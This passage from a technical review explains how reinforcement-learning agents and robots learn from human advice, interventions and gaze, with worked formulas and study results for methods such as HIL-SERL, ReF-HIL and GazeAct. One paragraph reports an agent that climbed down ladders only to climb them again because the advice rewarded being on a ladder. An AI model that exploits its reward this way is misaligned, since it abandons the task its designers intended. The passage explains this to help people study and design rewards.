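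Adding warnings such as "do not fall into chasms" to the advice roughly doubled the reward the agent earned. To use them, the agent adds up each action's Q-values across all the objects in view, so a jump towards a coin gets a lower total if there is a chasm behind it.

### Saying what the advice depends on

A person can also prevent some of these errors by pointing out which parts of the situation matter. Senft and colleagues proposed this as an extension of SPARC, their method in which a supervisor can correct each action before the robot carries it out. The supervisor highlights the relevant features, and the robot stores the action and its reward with those features alone, as a *partial state*. Every feature has a value between 0 and 1. In a new state, the robot compares the stored features with the current ones:

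similarity = 1 − average squared difference over the highlighted features

For each action, it takes the most similar partial state and multiplies the similarity by the stored reward. It then proposes the action with the highest result.

The example is a game about which animals eat which. Suppose the supervisor has the robot move the eagle to the rat and highlights both animals. The robot stores a distance of 0.2, an energy of 0.3 for the eagle and 0.9 for the rat, and a reward of 1. Later the distance is 0.4 and the energies are 0.3 and 0.7. The average squared difference is about 0.03, so the similarity is 0.97. If the robot also compared seven irrelevant features that had each changed by 0.8, the similarity would be only 0.54, and the robot might well propose a different action.

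But the fewer features someone highlights, the more easily a new situation matches them. If the supervisor highlighted only the eagle's energy, the robot would find a perfect match whenever the eagle's energy was at that level, even with the rat on the far side of the board. Senft and colleagues add that a supervisor may rely on something the robot doesn't represent.

The proposal came without results, but *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, describes a SPARC robot that stored its teacher's actions with partial states as it learned to support children in an educational game. The researchers expected the teacher to accept more of the robot's suggestions as it learned and to choose fewer actions herself, but neither number changed noticeably over 25 sessions. She wrote in her diary that the work became easier, but also that she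 kept dismissing suggestions, some of them good, because the robot made so many. Checking a suggestion takes time even if it is right. The study had only one teacher and no version of the robot that compared full states, so the benefit of highlighting remains unmeasured.

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) compares advice with and without reasons. The agent describes each situation as a list of facts. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the list might contain eight facts about nearby divers, the direction the submarine faces and its oxygen. An expert who says "go up" can add that low oxygen is the only reason. The agent then goes up whenever oxygen is low, whereas without the reason it would reuse the advice only when all eight facts hold. If each fact could be true or false independently, giving the reason would extend the advice from one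 of the 256 possible combinations to 128.

The expert could give advice three times in Kangaroo, a climbing game, and five times in Seaquest. Golivand and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5, write a set of near-optimal rules for each game and counted how many the trained agent followed. In Kangaroo, the agent followed 25 per cent of the rules without advice, 75 per cent when the expert named only actions, and 100 per cent when the expert also gave reasons. In Seaquest, the figures were 21, 44 and 75 per cent.

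An agent given rules by an expert will naturally do well on a test of rule-following, so the game scores are better evidence. Reasons raised the average reward from 40 to 110 in Seaquest, but only from 51 to 55 in Kangaroo. Both games were simplified versions with some of the dangers removed, and the published averages for this method include no measure of variation between runs. Still, it makes sense that reasons helped more in Seaquest if irrelevant facts change more often there.

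A reason can also be too broad. In an easy version of Kangaroo, which the agent could learn alone, the researchers gave it a rule in advance to go up whenever it was on a ladder. The agent began climbing down ladders to climb up them again. Their method raises the Q-value of an advised action above all the others in that state, so being on a ladder became valuable in itself, as arriving at the sink did for the watering robot with a badly designed bonus.

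### Saving advice for the states that matter

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave teachers a fixed number of suggestions and asked when to use them. The teachers were trained agents, so they could calculate how much was at stake in a state:

importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

When the watering robot in the home with one tap is at the shelf holding the empty can, going to the sink is worth 6.75 and the worst action is worth 5.06, so the importance is 1.69. At the sink with a full can, going to the plant is worth 12. Pouring the water away is worth 6.75 because the robot would have to refill the can, so the importance is 5.25. At the plant with a full can, pouring is worth 16 and going back to the sink is worth 9, so the importance is 7. A teacher with a threshold of 5 would stay silent at the shelf and give advice in the other two states.

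Torrey and Taylor compared four strategies:

| Strategy | When the teacher gives advice | How it wastes advice |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first states the student meets | Some of those states hardly matter |
| Importance advising | When importance reaches a threshold | The student may already know what to do |
| Mistake correcting | When the state is important and the student announces a wrong action | Hardly at all, but the student has to announce every action |
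| Predictive advising | When the state is important and the teacher predicts a wrong action | The prediction may be wrong |

In Pac-Man, the teacher could give up to 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Mistake correcting did best or tied for best throughout. Importance advising was usually a little better than early advising. Predictive advising came close to mistake correcting when the teacher predicted about 80 per cent of the student's moves correctly, but fell slightly below importance advising at 61 per cent. In mountain car, where teachers predicted only about half of the moves correctly, predictive advising had little or no advantage over early advising.

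These results somewhat favor the strategies that use a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher-student pair and reported the best. They also gave students low starting Q-values, because high ones would make a student try untested actions before it repeated an advised one.

One weakness of the importance formula is that a single disastrous action makes a state look important, even if the student would never choose that action and the others are all equally good. The formula also requires Q-values, which human teachers don't have, so they would have to rely on their sense of when a game is tense.

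The choice of teacher also matters when advice is limited. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that both a teacher's average score and how much its scores vary relative to that average are useful guides. Dagenais and David recommend that advisers give more advice when they are certain and less when they are not. In their tests, advice on 10 per cent of squares was significantly better than advice on 5 per cent only when the stated uncertainty was 0.4 or lower.

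### Learners that ask

A learner can also decide for itself when it needs help. The agent of Golivand and colleagues asks about the state in which its policy has the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over all actions a

If the watering robot chooses evenly among five actions, the entropy is 1.61. If it takes one action 92 per cent of the time and each of the others 2 per cent, the entropy is 0.39. In Blocks World, where the agent must stack blocks into one tower, an agent that asked five questions chosen this way learned faster and more steadily than one that asked none. The experiment did not include an agent that asked questions at random times.

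Learners like this tend to ask questions whose answers can't help them. Suppose there are two identical sinks equally far away. A robot that picks each one half the time has an entropy of 0.69 and will keep asking which to use, although both answers are right. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that when rewards are noisy, an agent may be very unsure how much reward an action will bring even though every plausible estimate favours the same action. Novelty is no better as a guide to when to ask, because the best action can be obvious in a new state and hard to pick in a familiar one.

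The driving agent in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) asks an expert for advice both when it lacks knowledge and when outcomes are unpredictable, because it treats unpredictability as a sign of danger. That may be sensible in traffic, where an expert might know a safer action, but some of the requests will be wasted. The agent has a total budget of requests, and its thresholds for asking adapt to its recent levels of uncertainty. Once it starts following the expert, it continues for a while, then has to wait before asking again.

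Ideally, an agent would ask for advice when the likely improvement in its choice is greater than the penalty for asking. *Learning to Trust* (2025) treats asking as an action with a penalty and estimates how reliable the adviser is. The probability that the adviser suggests an action is proportional to exp(λQ), where a higher λ means a more reliable adviser. Suppose the robot can go to the plant, worth 12, or fill the full can again, worth 9. With λ at 1, the adviser picks the plant 95 per cent of the time. If the robot alone would be right 60 per cent of the time, following the adviser gains about 0.35 × 3, or roughly 1 point, so the robot should ask if the penalty is smaller than that. With λ at 0.1, the adviser is right only 57 per cent of the time, so the robot shouldn't ask.

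But this calculation needs good Q-values. The method gets them by first solving the task without advice, which a beginner can't do.

### Interrupting a busy teacher

Someone teaching a robot at home probably has other things to do. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) designed a robot that asks for attention only if a minimum number of actions has passed since its last request and no action in the current state has received more positive than negative feedback. (The published pseudocode reverses the second condition.) The robot tries new actions half the time while the teacher is watching, and prefers actions the teacher has already approved while the teacher is away. The same timing rule could apply to requests for guidance instead of feedback.

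In a simulated task of sorting four cups by colour, the robot needed a person's attention on about 19 actions over 100 attempts. A robot that asked at regular intervals needed it on about 185 and learned more slowly.

Twelve people then taught a physical robot the same task while copying lists of words by hand. The robot took 12 actions under each of three arrangements:

| Who decides when the teacher watches | Actions with feedback | Words copied |
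|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 5.8 | 77 |
| The robot, at regular intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| The robot, when unsure and after a minimum gap | 3.0 | 136 |

Regular intervals alone account for 43 of the 59 extra words, so most of the increase came from having any schedule at all. The robot learned equally well under all three arrangements, but it had already practised for 47 actions, so 12 more could hardly have made a difference. People did not find any version significantly more annoying than the others.

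The rule's weakness is that it can fail after a single mistaken approval. If a distracted teacher presses "good" for a wrong action in a state where nothing else has been approved, the robot stops asking about that state and prefers the wrong action whenever the teacher is away.

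## How is guidance given to robots and neural-network learners?

A robot arm's action is usually a set of numbers, such as how far to move the hand along each of three axes and how far to turn it around each. These actions don't form a short list that a filter could narrow, and a person can't call out six numbers several times a second. People therefore guide such robots by taking over the controls, nudging the movement, or saying which way it should change.

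### From a list of actions to a range of numbers

Q-learning itself relies on a list, because its update needs the highest Q-value in the new state. If the actions are continuous, the robot can't check them all. A common solution uses two neural networks. The *critic* estimates Q-values and the *actor* proposes actions. The critic learns from the target

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action the actor proposes in the new state. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. This is the same kind of update as in virtual SARSA, since a′ comes from the agent's own policy even if a person is about to take over. The convergence result for tables does not carry over to networks, however.

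The program stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly draws random batches from it to train both networks. One human correction can therefore contribute to many updates, whereas Sophie learned from each guided action once.

Networks can also learn from human guidance when the agent chooses from a list of actions. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Islam, Das and colleagues had non-experts help five simulated drones defend an airport. The drones learned faster from people's corrections to an already trained policy than from demonstrations, and correcting took less effort than controlling all the drones.

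To learn from human actions, their network adds this term to its training loss:

max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the person's action, the maximum is over all actions a, and the margin l is 0 for a_E and positive for every other action. Suppose the person's action has a Q-value of 5, another action has 6, and the margin is 1. The term is then 7 − 5 = 2. It reaches zero only when the Q-value of the person's action is at least 1 higher than that of every other action, even if another action is really better. Similar penalties for departing from a person's actions are also common in robot learning.

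### HIL-SERL, step by step

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL that needs no such penalty. Training works like this:

1. A person operates the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier that looks at the camera images and gives a reward only when the task is finished.
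2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and the system stores these recordings in a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot starts practising. The person watches, holding a SpaceMouse, a device for steering in three dimensions, and can take over at any step. The person's action then replaces the robot's.
4. The system stores every step in a second buffer and copies the person's steps into the demonstration buffer.
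5. The program draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the networks and regularly sends the robot a new policy.
6. The person intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves.

The two buffers give human actions extra weight. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 20,000. A step from an intervention is in both, so the program draws it nearly eight times as often as one of the robot's own steps. This ratio grows as the robot keeps practising. Human experience still fills at least half of every batch even as the person's control over the robot's actions fades.

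The actor doesn't have to copy the person's movement. If that movement was slow, the critic can learn that a quicker one brings the reward sooner.

Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the critic overestimate values, especially early in training. Suppose the robot jams a plug against the edge of a socket, and a person frees it and finishes the job. The critic may then assign high values to the jammed position and the bad push that caused it, even though the robot can't yet free the plug by itself. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) attributes this kind of misplaced credit to treating all the steps of a rescued attempt alike.

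HIL-SERL uses a separate Q-learning network for the discrete part of the robot's action, which is whether the gripper opens, closes or stays as it is. With two grippers, there are nine combinations.

### What the interventions contributed

HIL-SERL learned 12 tasks on real robots and succeeded in all 100 test trials of each. Most took between one and two and a half hours of training. Luo, Xu and colleagues compared it with imitation, mainly with HG-DAgger, in which a person also takes over when the robot does badly but the robot then simply learns to copy the person's actions. These are some of the results:

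| Task | Training in hours | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Assemble a car dashboard, two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
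| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |
| Average of all 12 tasks | | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 | 5.4 |

For most tasks, the imitating robot had the same number of training episodes and about as many interventions, so the difference comes largely from how each robot used the human actions. For the last two tasks in the table, the comparison was instead with plain imitation of 200 demonstrations for flipping and 50 for whipping. Nobody corrected the whipping robot live, because a person can't usefully take over mid-stroke.

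In a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of interventions, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained the same system without them but gave it 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. It succeeded in 48 per cent of trials with the memory card, none with the dashboard and all with the pan. With neither demonstrations nor interventions, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks. For the first two tasks, then, correcting the robot where it was failing helped far more than recording many extra demonstrations in advance, while flipping with the pan did not require corrections.

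The perfect scores came from carefully restricted tasks. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, let objects move by up to 30 centimetres, compared with less than 10 in earlier set-ups, and put no limits on rotation. After 40 to 65 minutes of training per task, HIL-SERL closed a bin in 93 per cent of trials but pushed a T-shaped block into place in only 27 per cent, and it never hung a decorative knot on a hook. In the first ten minutes, HG-DAgger did better than the methods that learned from reward, because a robot that doesn't copy people needs longer to find out what works when there is so much more space to explore.

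### When human actions hold the robot back

Copying brings back an old problem. A typical compromise has the actor minimise

−Q(s, a) + λ (a − a_H)²

where a_H is the human action and λ is the weight on imitation. Suppose an action is a single number, the person usually chooses 0.2, and the best choice is 0.6. If the Q-value falls by the square of the distance from 0.6 and λ is 1, the actor settles at 0.4. It stops halfway even though its Q-values are perfect. With λ at 0.3, it gets to about 0.51.

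Zhao and colleagues' own method, SiLRI, therefore changes λ from state to state. A network estimates how much human actions vary in each state. The robot has to stay close to human actions where they are consistent, and gets more freedom where they vary, often because the task demands precision. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ rose above 1 early on and later settled around 0.3.

Removing imitation from SiLRI added about 13 minutes to the robot's learning time in the bin task. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the robot at first learned as quickly as with the full method, but its success rate fell as more flawed interventions came in. In the knot task, SiLRI reached a steady 100 per cent success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger dropped to 40 per cent.

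Without any imitation, the actor depends entirely on the critic's accuracy. It is trained to choose the actions with the highest Q-values, including untried ones that the critic overestimates, and correcting these errors by trial is slow on real hardware. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw robots return to bad states even after repeated human corrections. They attribute this to overestimated Q-values, which they say arise partly because the networks are updated many times for each new piece of experience. Their method discards the highest estimates and favors actions whose bad outcomes are least severe.

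### A fence around human actions

In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose letting the robot improve freely near human actions and restricting it elsewhere. They call the permitted region the Human Action Fence.

The system first trains a separate reference policy on successful human experience. In state s, this policy chooses the action a_ref. Another network learns a score H(s, a), which is high for actions close to those people have taken in similar states. An action is inside the fence if

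H(s, a) ≥ 0.9 × H(s, a_ref)

Inside the fence, the critic uses its learned Q-values and the actor pays no penalty for differing from the person. Outside, the critic replaces the Q-value with

(value of a_ref) − c − (distance from a_ref)²

where c is the cost of one step. Suppose a_ref is worth 8, c is 0.05, and the network imagines that an untried action half a unit away is worth 11. If that action is outside the fence, its value becomes 8 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 7.7. It can't outrank the reference action, and the squared distance pushes the actor back towards the fence.

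In the earlier example, a robot whose fence runs from 0 to 0.7 can reach the best action, 0.6. If the fence ends at 0.5, the robot can improve only up to 0.5. The fence therefore works like an action filter for continuous actions, with its boundary learned from what people did.

The 0.9 threshold can make the fence narrow. The score adds up bell-shaped curves centred on human actions, so if people always chose a_ref, the fence would extend less than half a standard deviation of the curve to each side of it. The threshold can also exclude a whole strategy. If people grasp a cup from the left 60 per cent of the time and from the right 40 per cent, and a_ref is the left grasp, the right grasp scores about two thirds as much and so falls outside the fence.

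ReF-HIL also uses human experience to correct the critic directly. If the critic's value for a_ref is lower than the reference network's, training raises it but sets no upper limit. Training also lowers the values of up to ten actions the robot itself took just before each intervention. People can also mark states from which the robot can't recover, and the critic learns to predict only step costs from those states.

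Luo, Wang and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, starting every task with 20 demonstrations. These are the success rates without human help, from 60 trials each:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
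| Pick up and insert a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. HIL-SERL originally needed longer than that on nearly all its tasks, so its low scores here probably reflect its training speed more than what it could eventually learn. The trials also tested only one trained policy per method and task, and a second training run might have given different results.

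On cable routing, the fence contributed less to the robot's success than the corrections to the critic. Removing the fence reduced the success rate by 18 percentage points, while removing the corrections reduced it from 95 to 47 per cent. On the gear task, the robot did better without the fence, succeeding every time and finishing in about half as many steps. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that a fence helps little on a task that needs only small local adjustments, and can get in the way, particularly if the human corrections were inconsistent.

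They also tested their central claim by adding an imitation penalty inside the fence on the cable task. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45 per cent of the time with the penalty and 90 per cent without it. The reference policy, trained on human data alone, reached 65 per cent. These results fit the idea that imitation holds back later progress, but each version had only one training run. The penalty also had a fixed weight, equal to that of the reward objective, and might have done less harm if that weight had faded during training.

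### Giving a direction instead of an action

Someone who can't steer a robot well may still see that it should have gone further left. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses such judgements to train a helper model, which then guides the robot in the person's place.

The robot first takes random actions. After each one, the person says whether the action was right or which way it should have changed. The helper, φ, learns to predict these corrections from the state and the action. Each correction has a fixed size, for example 20 degrees for a walking robot. When the robot later proposes an action a₀, the helper adjusts it repeatedly:

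a₁ = a₀ + φ(s, a₀), a₂ = a₁ + φ(s, a₁), and so on

The helper corrects the robot's proposed action in rounds, stopping when the changes become small or after a set number of rounds. For example, if the robot proposes a heading that is 70 degrees off, three corrections of 20 degrees reduce the error to 10 degrees. The robot then carries out the adjusted action, and the result goes into the replay buffer. The helper guides every second episode and lets the robot explore on its own in the others. After a set number of episodes, the helper stops giving guidance.

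Schiavi and colleagues tested this in two simulations, with programs supplying the labels. In a billiards game, the robot earned a reward only for pocketing a ball. With 500 to 1,000 directions, it needed about a third fewer training steps than without help. It needed five times as many labels to get the same benefit when they marked only whether a shot was good.

In the other simulation, a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal 5 to 15 metres away without hitting anything. It learned almost nothing on its own but did well with 350 to 500 directions. Good-or-bad labels again did much worse, requiring about ten times as many. Demonstrations did better than directions here, with only 50 to 100 labels, but so did a simple rule to head for the goal. In billiards, where no simple rule worked as well, directions were at least as good as the same number of demonstrations.

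The researchers then gave 500 directions themselves, each time choosing "already optimal", "clockwise" or "counterclockwise". This took less than 40 minutes, or under five seconds per direction. They used these directions to train the walking policy in simulation, then ran it on a real robot, which got through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. They did not report a success rate.

A helper can also adjust a robot that has finished learning. After the researchers rotated the walking robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 directions raised it to 82. But in a very different building, letting the helper change the heading by any amount lowered the success rate from the original policy's 68 per cent to 61 and raised collisions from 4 to 21 per cent. A path-planning program with the same freedom reached 93 per cent success, so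 better headings existed but the helper hadn't learned them.

Directions also work poorly when there are two good answers. If an obstacle is straight ahead and half the labels are left and half are right, the helper learns the average, which is to keep going straight. A trainer can avoid this by consistently choosing the same side. When the labels always favoured one side, the robot passed obstacles on that side 96 per cent of the time, and its success rate did not fall.

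### What other operators do

Much of the evidence so far comes from researchers guiding their own robots. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), for example, one operator handled every task and method, knew which method was running, and trained each pairing of task and method only once.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control, as each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The researchers judged the corrections using Q-values from robots that had already learned the tasks. Depending on the person, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. About 30 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before.

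These people stepped in mostly when the robot had made little progress for a while, and much less often in response to a single bad action. A rule based on recent progress predicted 61 per cent of their interventions, while one based on the quality of the current action predicted 45 per cent, but more than four in five of the progress rule's predictions were wrong. In the study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, two operators each watched the same 100 videos of failures five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of their marks shifted by over a third of a second between viewings, and one operator's sometimes shifted by more than three seconds.

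Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat human takeovers as hints about where to explore. Their method adds a small bonus to the value of every step under human control. With an ordinary critic, this would also reward the mistake that made the person step in. If the bonus is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, up to 0.45 can pass back to that mistake. They therefore train two critics, the first of which learns from the task reward alone. The second adds the bonus but takes the value of the next state from the first, which keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. The actor learns from the second critic, with a light imitation penalty.

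Four people then each trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods, and this method did best. On real robots, it completed a two-armed bag-packing task in 50 per cent of trials, while a method with imitation but no bonus never completed it. Training real robots on three single-arm tasks again relied on one person.

The operator's skill matters less if the robot can overrule them. In the block-pushing task, Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. SiLRI's success rate was about 74 per cent and varied little between the two operators, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63 per cent and varied much more. The comparison involved two people, with one training run each per method.

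*BlenDAgger* (2026) did recruit beginners, 14 people who rated their experience with robot arms at an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. They tried both taking full control of the robot and a method that blends the person's input with the robot's own movement, so that a nudge is enough. But that robot learns by imitation. None of these studies shows how well a group of beginners could guide a physical robot that learns from reward.

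### Guidance or demonstration?

While a person has the controls, the robot cannot choose its actions, so a takeover is a short demonstration. HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the person's actions, which is learning from demonstration however brief the takeovers are. HIL-SERL uses the same takeovers to bring the robot into useful situations, then uses the reward to evaluate the actions. This is much closer to guidance. The results support this, since its robots worked almost twice as fast as the ones that imitated people. ReF-HIL's robot completed one cable-routing attempt in 57 steps, while the quickest of its 20 demonstrations took 61.

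The length of an intervention also affects what kind of guidance it gives. Correcting a few steps resembles action advice that the robot always obeys, while finishing the whole task for it is a demonstration. A single training session can include both. Under Zhao and colleagues' written rules, the operator does the first three to five episodes entirely by hand, then leaves the robot alone the first time it goes badly off course. If the robot makes the same mistake twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier in the next episode. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

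In CueLearner, a person gives feedback on actions the robot has already taken, and the helper turns it into guidance for later actions, when the person may no longer be watching. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates the takeovers. Its model detects when exploration is unproductive and steers the robot back to a promising state. This reduced human interventions by 57 per cent compared with earlier methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6 per cent. The robot still receives guidance before it acts, but most of that guidance no longer comes directly from a person.

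## Does human gaze help an agent learn where to look?

Human gaze has helped robots and image-reading models when training used it as a loose hint, but has often made them worse when training forced them to follow it closely. The hint may not have to come from a person, because some newer methods find the important parts of an image by themselves.

Here, "guiding attention" means helping an agent learn which parts of an image matter, whereas clicking on the flour in Sophie's Kitchen limited Sophie to actions involving the flour. Sophie received each object's identity and location from the game, but a robot with a camera receives only pixels and has to learn which of them matter. Suppose the watering robot has a camera, and a person looks at the water level in its can. The robot can still fill the can, pour or go to the plant, but if training uses the gaze, its network will give the water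 level more weight when choosing among those actions. Highlighting features for a SPARC robot has a similar effect, but only if someone has already turned the scene into a list of named features.

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of guidance as an attention map, which gives a weight to each part of what the agent sees. An eye tracker can record this map while a person demonstrates a task, so collecting it takes little extra effort. This is why most of the methods below learn by imitation and only some learn from reward.

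### Masks, penalties and blurring

A network that learns from images can pick up the wrong cue. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that learns to drive by imitation. A dashboard light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the network can predict braking perfectly from that light and never learn about traffic lights. The driver's gaze shows which cues matter, because the driver was looking at the road.

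Before training, a program turns the gaze points into a mask, with a bright spot wherever the person looked. In GABRIL, the mask for each moment also includes fainter spots from just before and after. The later spots are useful because people tend to look at things shortly before they matter.

The older ways of using a mask change the agent's input. AGIL (2018) multiplies the image by the mask and gives the network both the original and the masked version. ViSaRL (2024) adds the mask to the image as an extra channel. Both need a mask while the agent is acting, when no person is there to provide one, so another network has to predict where a person would look.

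GABRIL uses the mask only in training. It measures which parts of the image most strongly activate the network's last image-processing layer, and adds the squared difference between that map and the mask to the training error. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared it with other methods on 15 Atari games. In a second version of each game, the screen also showed the player's previous action, a misleading cue like the dashboard light. These are the average improvements over plain imitation:

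| Method | Use of human gaze | Normal games | Games with a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra input layer | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | Masked copy of the image | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| GABRIL | Penalty during training | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO | None; hides random objects during training | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| OREO with GABRIL | Penalty during training | 21.9% | 29.3% |

In the normal games, gaze did no better on average than hiding objects at random, but it had a clear advantage when the screen contained something that predicted the right action without causing it. GABRIL also worked reasonably well in two games when only a fifth of the data included gaze. However, it relies on the person ignoring the misleading cue, and real drivers sometimes glance at the dashboard.

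An earlier method, EXPAND, changes the irrelevant parts of the image instead, and it works with Q-learning. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had a person review a recent attempt every few episodes. The person labels actions as good or bad and marks the objects that mattered with boxes, helped by software that detects and tracks objects. The program then makes several copies of the image, blurs everything outside the boxes by different amounts, and trains the network to give each copy the same Q-values as the original. (The published formula blurs the inside of the boxes, but the text and the example image show the opposite.)

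Suppose the watering robot's network gives pouring a Q-value of 12, but only 7 when the program blurs the wallpaper. The network has been relying on the wallpaper, so training treats the difference of 5 as an error to reduce. Guan and colleagues report that EXPAND needed over 30 per cent fewer human signals than learning from labels alone. Adding boxes to a label takes extra time, though, so the saving in human effort may be smaller than the saving in signals.

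Gaps in a person's knowledge also affect what the network learns. Someone who doesn't know about the second tap behind the plant will leave it outside the boxes, and the network will learn to give the same Q-values whether or not the tap is visible.

### One loss function, term by term

The recent robot studies use *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Such a model divides each image into patches and gives each patch a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, trained one by minimising

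L = L_action + λ Σ G_j log(G_j / S_j), summed over all patches j

L_action is the error in predicting the human operator's movements. G_j is the share of the operator's gaze that fell on patch j, and S_j is the share of the model's attention on that patch. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's attention matches the operator's gaze exactly. λ sets how much a mismatch counts relative to a wrongly predicted movement.

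Suppose an operator is about to put a cup on a plate, with 80 per cent of their gaze on the cup and 20 per cent on the plate. The model gives 20 per cent of its attention to the cup, 20 per cent to the plate and 60 per cent to the background. If we treat each of the three as a single patch, the sum is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.2), or about 1.11. If the model shifts 30 percentage points of its attention from the background to the cup, the sum falls to 0.38.

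The background adds nothing to the sum because the operator never looked at it. Attention to the background raises the penalty only indirectly, by leaving less attention for the cup. If the cup's share fell to 1 per cent, the cup's term alone would be 3.5. The penalty is therefore large mainly when the model misses what the operator looked at, and fairly small when the model also attends to other things.

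### Real gaze against cheaper substitutes

For GazeAct, 20 people operated a two-armed robot through 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the robot's camera feed. Pani and colleagues tested the gaze penalty on 18 of the tasks, with 100 trials per task. The average success rate rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent. The gains ranged from 3 points for hammering a nail to 25 for putting a cup on a plate. They were about as large in familiar scenes as in altered ones.

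The penalty helped only when its weight, λ, was very small. On six of the tasks, the model succeeded 59.5 per cent of the time without the penalty and 73.5 per cent with λ at 0.001. The success rate fell to 58.0 per cent at 0.01 and 38.0 per cent at 10. Since the best weight was the smallest one tested, an even weaker penalty might do better. The results on these six tasks may slightly overstate the benefit because the same tasks were used to compare the weights, but success rates on the other 12 still rose by an average of 8.8 points.

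Pani and colleagues then replaced the recorded gaze with other targets on the same six tasks:

| Target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| Every patch equally | 49.5% |
| The centre of the image | 55.5% |
| No target | 59.5% |
| Gaze predicted by another network | 67.2% |
| Recorded gaze of the operators | 73.5% |

Guiding the model's attention toward an arbitrary target made results worse, so the benefit depends on where attention is guided. Predicted gaze gave a little over half the improvement that recorded gaze did. Predicted gaze still relies on human input, because the networks that produce it learn from recordings of where people looked in other videos.

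Recorded gaze might have done better still with cleaner data. The operators saw one camera view at a time, and a program worked out where the point they were looking at lay in the other views. In a sample of five tasks, the program failed to do this for between 20 and 30 per cent of the wrist-camera targets. It then used the centre of the image instead, which made the robot perform worse when it was the only target.

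Predicted gaze may be enough where eye tracking is impractical. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) used it with the same kind of penalty and raised success on a set of simulated tasks from 85.9 to 95.5 per cent. Pani and colleagues later used recorded gaze and raised success on the same tasks from 57.9 to 69.6 per cent, but the baselines differ so much that the gains are weak evidence of which source is better.

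### Copying gaze and being guided by it

The most detailed comparison of ways to use gaze is *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (November 2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues recorded 58 people in 7,109 trials as they counted objects (2,652 trials), answered questions about charts (2,312) or searched crowded pictures (2,145). Participants could zoom in and mark objects they had already counted.

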